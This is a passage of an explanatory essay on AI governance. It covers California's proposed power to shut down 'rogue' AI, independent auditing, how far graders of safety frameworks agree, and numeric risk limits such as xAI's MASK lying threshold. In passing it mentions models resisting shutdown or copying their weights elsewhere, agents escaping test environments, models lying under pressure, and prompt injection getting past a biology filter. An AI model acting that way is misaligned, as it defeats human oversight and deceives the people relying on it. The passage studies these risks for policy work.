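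The developer would have the first duty to act. It would need to work out a plan with its cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, podcast host Rob Wiblin adds that independent evaluators would check the plan. The developer would also have to test how a shutdown could fail, for instance if the model resisted it or copied its weights elsewhere.

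Under the proposal, the state could step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, UA.News reports. State law already defines catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters. But neither the law nor the proposal specifies how probable the event must be.

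The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while the developer challenged it, unless a court granted the developer a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. For example, if agents had broken out of one test environment, they would normally have to try cutting those agents off before switching off a chatbot used by millions of people. Officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

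Wiblin expects companies to challenge such a law in court on several grounds, including free speech and the lack of a hearing before the shutdown. The second argument has failed in other dangerous industries. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that requires inspectors to stop work at a coal mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. California's law would probably be easier to defend in court with a similar deadline, because each day of a mistaken shutdown could cost a developer a lot of money.

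This power would do little about a weak framework, because a developer with a poor safety argument but no sign of imminent danger would not meet the test. Officials would also have to know about the danger in time. The proposals would require developers to report most serious incidents within 48 hours and imminent catastrophic risks within 24, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Neither deadline helps when the developer has not noticed the incident, as OpenAI says happened with the Hugging Face attack.

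Two other parts of the plan apply more directly to frameworks. According to Wiblin, developers would have to prove that they comply with the state's standards, and a court could forbid further model development without that proof. The state could also cap the share of computing power that a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. A judge could enforce the cap because it is a number, even though it doesn't measure risk. Wiblin warns that companies could evade the cap by relabelling the research unless the law defines that research tightly.

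Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that in late November Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that on 1 December he announced plans for an executive order so that agencies could start preparing. When the laws take effect depends on how they pass. Wiblin explains that, by default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. CalMatters reports that a law passed in a special session could also take effect immediately, but Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends, which matches the state constitution.

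### When the developer complies only on paper

A company can meet every deadline in an order and change very little. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to have outside assessors examine its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During the period PwC examined, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

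An assessor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers, CalMatters reports. Under the model order, the regulator therefore chooses the tester and receives the raw results.

Reviewers can also tighten their demands with each rejection. The first might leave the developer free to decide how to repair its argument. If the next version has the same fault, the reviewer has good grounds to prescribe the test and attach a consequence, as American banking regulators did when they restricted Wells Fargo's growth. English judges rejected two climate plans in three years without taking that step. An order should hold the developer to the framework as it stood on the day of the finding. Otherwise, the developer could escape the order by lowering its own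 standard.

### Release before the review ends

A company sometimes gains more by going ahead without approval than it loses in penalties. In August 2021 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, completed its $7.1 billion purchase of the cancer-test company Grail while the European Commission was still examining the deal. The Commission fined it €432 million in 2023, saying Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe Grail if the deal fell through. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the deal, so Illumina no longer owed the fine. An AI developer could make a similar gamble on the Commission's powers, since lawyers already dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers models under test.

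Penalties in AI law are small by comparison. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in the maximum SB 53 penalty, $1 million, in about 53 minutes. The EU's maximum, 3% of annual revenue, equals about eleven days of revenue.

A court can forbid a release while it considers the case, but an applicant needs strong evidence to get that order. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. Few people could prove that an AI model is likely to cause such harm. A statute that bars release until the review is over avoids this problem, but it should also give the reviewer a deadline.

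Even a clear order may not hold if another government wants the opposite. Sable Offshore, a Texas company, wanted to reopen a Californian oil pipeline that had been idle since it burst in 2015. In October 2025 the state's fire marshal found that Sable still had safety steps to complete. According to KEYT's *Judge upholds injunction despite forced restart of local oil production* (2026), Sable then argued that the pipeline counted as interstate and asked federal regulators to take over. On 13 March 2026 the Trump administration ordered a restart under a Cold War law on national defence supplies, and oil was flowing the next day. A state judge had required at least ten court days' notice before any restart. She upheld her injunction three days after the oil began flowing, but it had not stopped. KEYT's *California Attorney General files lawsuit in federal court challenging forced restart* (2026)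 reports that California has sued over the federal order, calling its justifications "patently unreasoned".

An AI developer could try the same thing if California blocked its model. Trump has opposed state AI laws, and the federal government could claim military need at least as easily for a leading AI model as for a pipeline.

### Models that nobody can recall

Even a well-drafted court order can come too late. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week, someone had posted them online, and copies kept circulating even though Meta asked websites to remove them. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

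A court can order a company to destroy a model while the company still controls every copy. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. Before a model is released, a judge can also order the developer to keep the weights on its own servers. After the weights are released, the judge can still stop the developer from issuing improved versions and order large hosting companies to remove their copies, which would slow casual users more than determined ones.

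A reviewer also needs different evidence when a developer plans to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filter, so a result of 12 successes in 2,000 attempts with the filter on would be almost no evidence of how dangerous the model is. The tester would have to attack the model with the filter removed and its safety training undone, and the developer would have to use those results to justify publication before releasing the weights.

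## Would different reviewers agree, and would a number help?

An order that blocks a release is hard to defend if a second reviewer, given the same documents, would have passed the framework. Researchers have worked on grading AI safety frameworks since 2024, but none of the main efforts has published a measure of how often its graders agree.

### Three attempts at grading

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. The credibility criterion, which is close to a reasons review, covers whether the framework's measures would plausibly keep risk acceptable, whether evidence supports this and whether experts agree. The paper suggests applying the rubric through a survey of outside researchers, an audit with access to confidential information, or a Delphi study, in which people grade separately, discuss their reasons and then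 grade again. A Delphi study would show how far graders disagree and whether discussion helps, but the paper does not include one. Alaga and colleagues expected some inconsistent scores because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and they thought few people might be able to grade credibly.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Meta scored highest, at 22%, on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept. The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI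 also checked whether a commitment was present rather than whether it was any good, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

Two SaferAI researchers split the first round of scoring between them, two more reviewed the results, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show that a separate team would have reached them, because the second pair had seen the first pair's work. SaferAI publishes its reasoning and the quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any they doubt. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

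The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies and asked them for grades in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that everyone gave a C or that As and Fs averaged out.

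Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek received an F, although the institute lists all three as having no published framework. The panel must have given the first two credit for something other than a published framework.

There is no direct measure of agreement, so the best available check is to compare different organisations' results. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about the companies below them. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the institute gave DeepMind a C overall and Meta a D+. A third project, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI explains that the others also count things like safety research, while it graded only written commitments. That is reasonable, but its own ranking of the two companies is fragile. If all 65 criteria had equal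 weight, raising DeepMind from 25% to 50% on about three of them would reverse the order.

Graders can even disagree about what a framework contains. SaferAI reported that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse. But a grading sheet that the Future of Life Institute prepared in late 2025 lists such a threshold, xAI's commitment that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. SaferAI may have had a reason not to count this figure, but a company facing a penalty would want to know whether a regulator would count it.

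### What happens when somebody measures agreement

Researchers in neighbouring fields have measured how well reviewers agree, with mixed results. For *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 add-on skills for AI agents used in medical research. They gave the same rank to only 37% of the skills, and their scores differed by 14 points on average. The experts had no shared examples to calibrate their judgement.

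Agreement was better in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 60% of the controls and were within one level on all but one. They differed mainly where the evidence was a written description rather than something they could inspect. A document might describe scanning for security flaws without showing that the system enforced it. Most published safety frameworks offer reviewers this weaker kind of evidence.

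It also matters whether reviewers see the same evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, reports that two panels working from the same evidence file differed on 13% of their ratings. In a larger set of comparisons where the files also differed, the figure was 25%. A regulator could therefore probably improve agreement with little effort by giving every reviewer the same file and some worked examples.

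Neither different reviewers nor a number would help much with the disagreement reported in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. One expert would systematically score high where another scored low because they had different views of what an AI system should do for someone in distress, not because they were careless.

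These studies are small, and none is about safety frameworks. But reviewers of frameworks might well split in the same way, agreeing on whether a test took place and disagreeing on whether it was enough. The earlier objection about hidden limits applies here too, because a reviewer who fears a catastrophe more will ask for more evidence. Averaging the grades hides this disagreement. A regulator would learn more from seeing each reviewer's grade and reasons, as judges on an appeal court publish their dissents.

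### Skill, access and independence

Few people have all the skills a full review needs, such as knowing how a biological attack might work, breaking a filter, and noticing when an argument doesn't follow. Even the outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case, which covered one danger from one model, needed a team of six.

Reviewers who have only public documents can't do much of this work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies also rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models' weights, so the institute can't assess it. A company with good practices may get the same grade as one with poor practices because it wrote a worse document.

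Auditors with inside access have described other limits. In August 2025, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 after seeing records of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. METR said that its conclusions depended partly on those answers being true, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. Readers could not check whether those staff had changed anything important. One expert on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time" and cited the companies' minimal spending on outside evaluations as a further reason for doubt.

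None of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Some of this may be changing. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has separate provisions on choosing external reviewers, on their access and on redactions. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies whether their evaluators had financial or governance ties to them or depended on them commercially.

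Money can influence reviewers even without an explicit threat. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how strong the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described can be. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Between 2009 and 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

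Under the old system, the factories had a precise numerical standard, but it didn't make their auditors honest: many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. California's plan to license verifiers would face the same problem if developers chose and paid their own verifiers.

### The case for a number

Supporters of numerical limits still have good arguments. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, argued in 2025 that companies should calculate the chance of losing control of a very powerful system before they release it, and that saying they feel good about it isn't enough.

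With a number, a developer can predict the result of a review. It can run the test itself, see that 3% of attacks succeed when the limit is 1%, and fix the filter before it applies for permission. American banks complained that they could not predict the result when the Federal Reserve rejected their capital plans on qualitative grounds.

A common figure also makes it easier to treat companies equally. Without one, a regulator that accepts "robust" safeguards from one developer and rejects them from another has to explain the difference, and may not be able to. If both face the same limit and the same test, a small company can insist on being treated the way a large one was.

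A number would also make reviewers less swayed by good writing. A safety framework can be dozens of pages long, and a company with good lawyers can make modest evidence sound impressive. SaferAI adds that outsiders find it hard to examine a risk tolerance that is only implicit in a company's safeguards. An explicit figure makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards.

Some researchers have started to produce the estimates that such limits would need. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity experts about epidemics caused by people, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA were screened. SaferAI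 has built models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that divide an attack into steps and estimate how much AI changes the odds at each one.

### The case against

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There is no track record to base them on, and no theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the probability of an asteroid impact. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in their view, writing that judgement as a percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is.

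The estimates vary. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks discussing their reasons. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so the gap overstates the spread among experts in general. Still, a legal limit of 1% would be useless if passing depended on which of these groups the regulator had hired.

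Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against estimates of extinction, because there is no record to base them on. It is weaker against figures like the share of attacks that get past a filter, which testers can measure. The survey of biosecurity experts falls between the two, because experts know a good deal about past outbreaks and laboratory accidents but very little about how many people would use an AI model to cause an outbreak.

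False precision gave NASA's managers unearned confidence in the space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. But because the managers had stated a figure, Feynman could point out that it implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. He would have had a harder time refuting a claim that the risk was "acceptably low".

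A company that sets its own limit may also choose one it knows it can meet, such as a figure just above its latest result. If a regulator sets the limit instead, companies and their auditors can misreport the measurements, as in Gujarat.

### When developers set their own figure

A middle course is for each developer to state and defend its own limit. Future of Life Institute's grading sheet quotes the phrase "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" from Anthropic's 2025 policy. A regulator could accept that uncertainty and still ask for a figure and the reasons behind it. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar demand when it faulted Switzerland for not quantifying its own emissions limit.

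xAI tried this for less than a year. Its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model, and xAI kept both in that December's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). One was the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions. The other was that a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Neither version explains why these were the right limits.

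A reviewer can still check the figures against the 50% limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports that the model lied on 49% of MASK questions in one mode and 46% in the other. It also gives 43% for the earlier Grok 4, which was already on sale when xAI set the limit. The test has 1,000 questions, so the 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the true rate on similar questions could be above the limit.

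For biology, the same document reports that xAI's filter missed 3% of direct requests but 20% of those that used prompt injection, a way of getting past a filter. The model might still have refused some of the requests the filter missed, so the 20% figure doesn't prove a breach. But a reviewer would ask whether the limit of 1 in 20 applies when users are trying to get around the safeguards, as anyone seeking a weapon would.

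A limit can also be easy to check but irrelevant to the risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The Future of Life Institute similarly noted in its grading sheet that xAI hadn't tied either figure to a threat scenario.

xAI had removed both figures from its framework by June 2026. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) calls the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios difficult to predict, but also commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. A reviewer could ask to see those estimates, and California's Attorney General could ask for the justification that SB 53 requires a developer to publish when it materially changes its framework. xAI continued to report MASK results, and it corrected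 the one in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it. Because the framework sets no limit, neither the original nor the corrected result could count as a failure.

A stated limit is more useful when the developer also shows how it calculated the risk. Suppose a developer claims that the risk of its model enabling a mass-casualty biological attack is "acceptably low". A reviewer can ask for the tests, but no particular result would contradict the claim. Now suppose the developer sets its limit at 1 in 10,000 a year and shows that it expects to meet it exactly:

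| Step | Developer's estimate | How a reviewer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to use the model for such an attack each year | 20 | Compare it with banned accounts and police records |
| Share of them who get past the safeguards | 0.5% | Hire testers to attack the safeguards |
| Share of those who then succeed because of the model | 0.1% | Question experts, or run trials with harmless laboratory tasks |

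The expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.005 × 0.001, or 0.0001 a year, which is 1 in 10,000. If outside testers get past the safeguards 4% of the time instead of 0.5%, the risk is eight times as high, or 1 in 1,250. The developer has missed its own limit and must either improve the safeguards or defend a higher limit.

The last estimate is much harder to test. If experts put it anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the yearly risk could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The developer's limit lies in the middle of that range, so the developer can't honestly claim to have met it. But the reviewer now knows which estimate makes the risk so uncertain and what kind of study might narrow it.

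A developer could avoid all this by setting its limit at 1 in 100. A reviewer would then have to say whether 1 in 100 is too high, which is an outcome review. Comparison with other companies would put some pressure on the developer, provided they all defined the harm in the same way. If a rival had committed to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to explain why its model should be allowed a hundred times the risk. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies that judge their risk by comparison with competitors could weaken their standards together.

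Regulators can reasonably hold a developer to its own limit on something testers can measure, such as how often a filter fails. For the yearly chance of a catastrophe, they should probably demand the calculation and a range that reflects the uncertainty, but not let a single estimate decide the release. Similarly, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on whether a model has crossed those thresholds.
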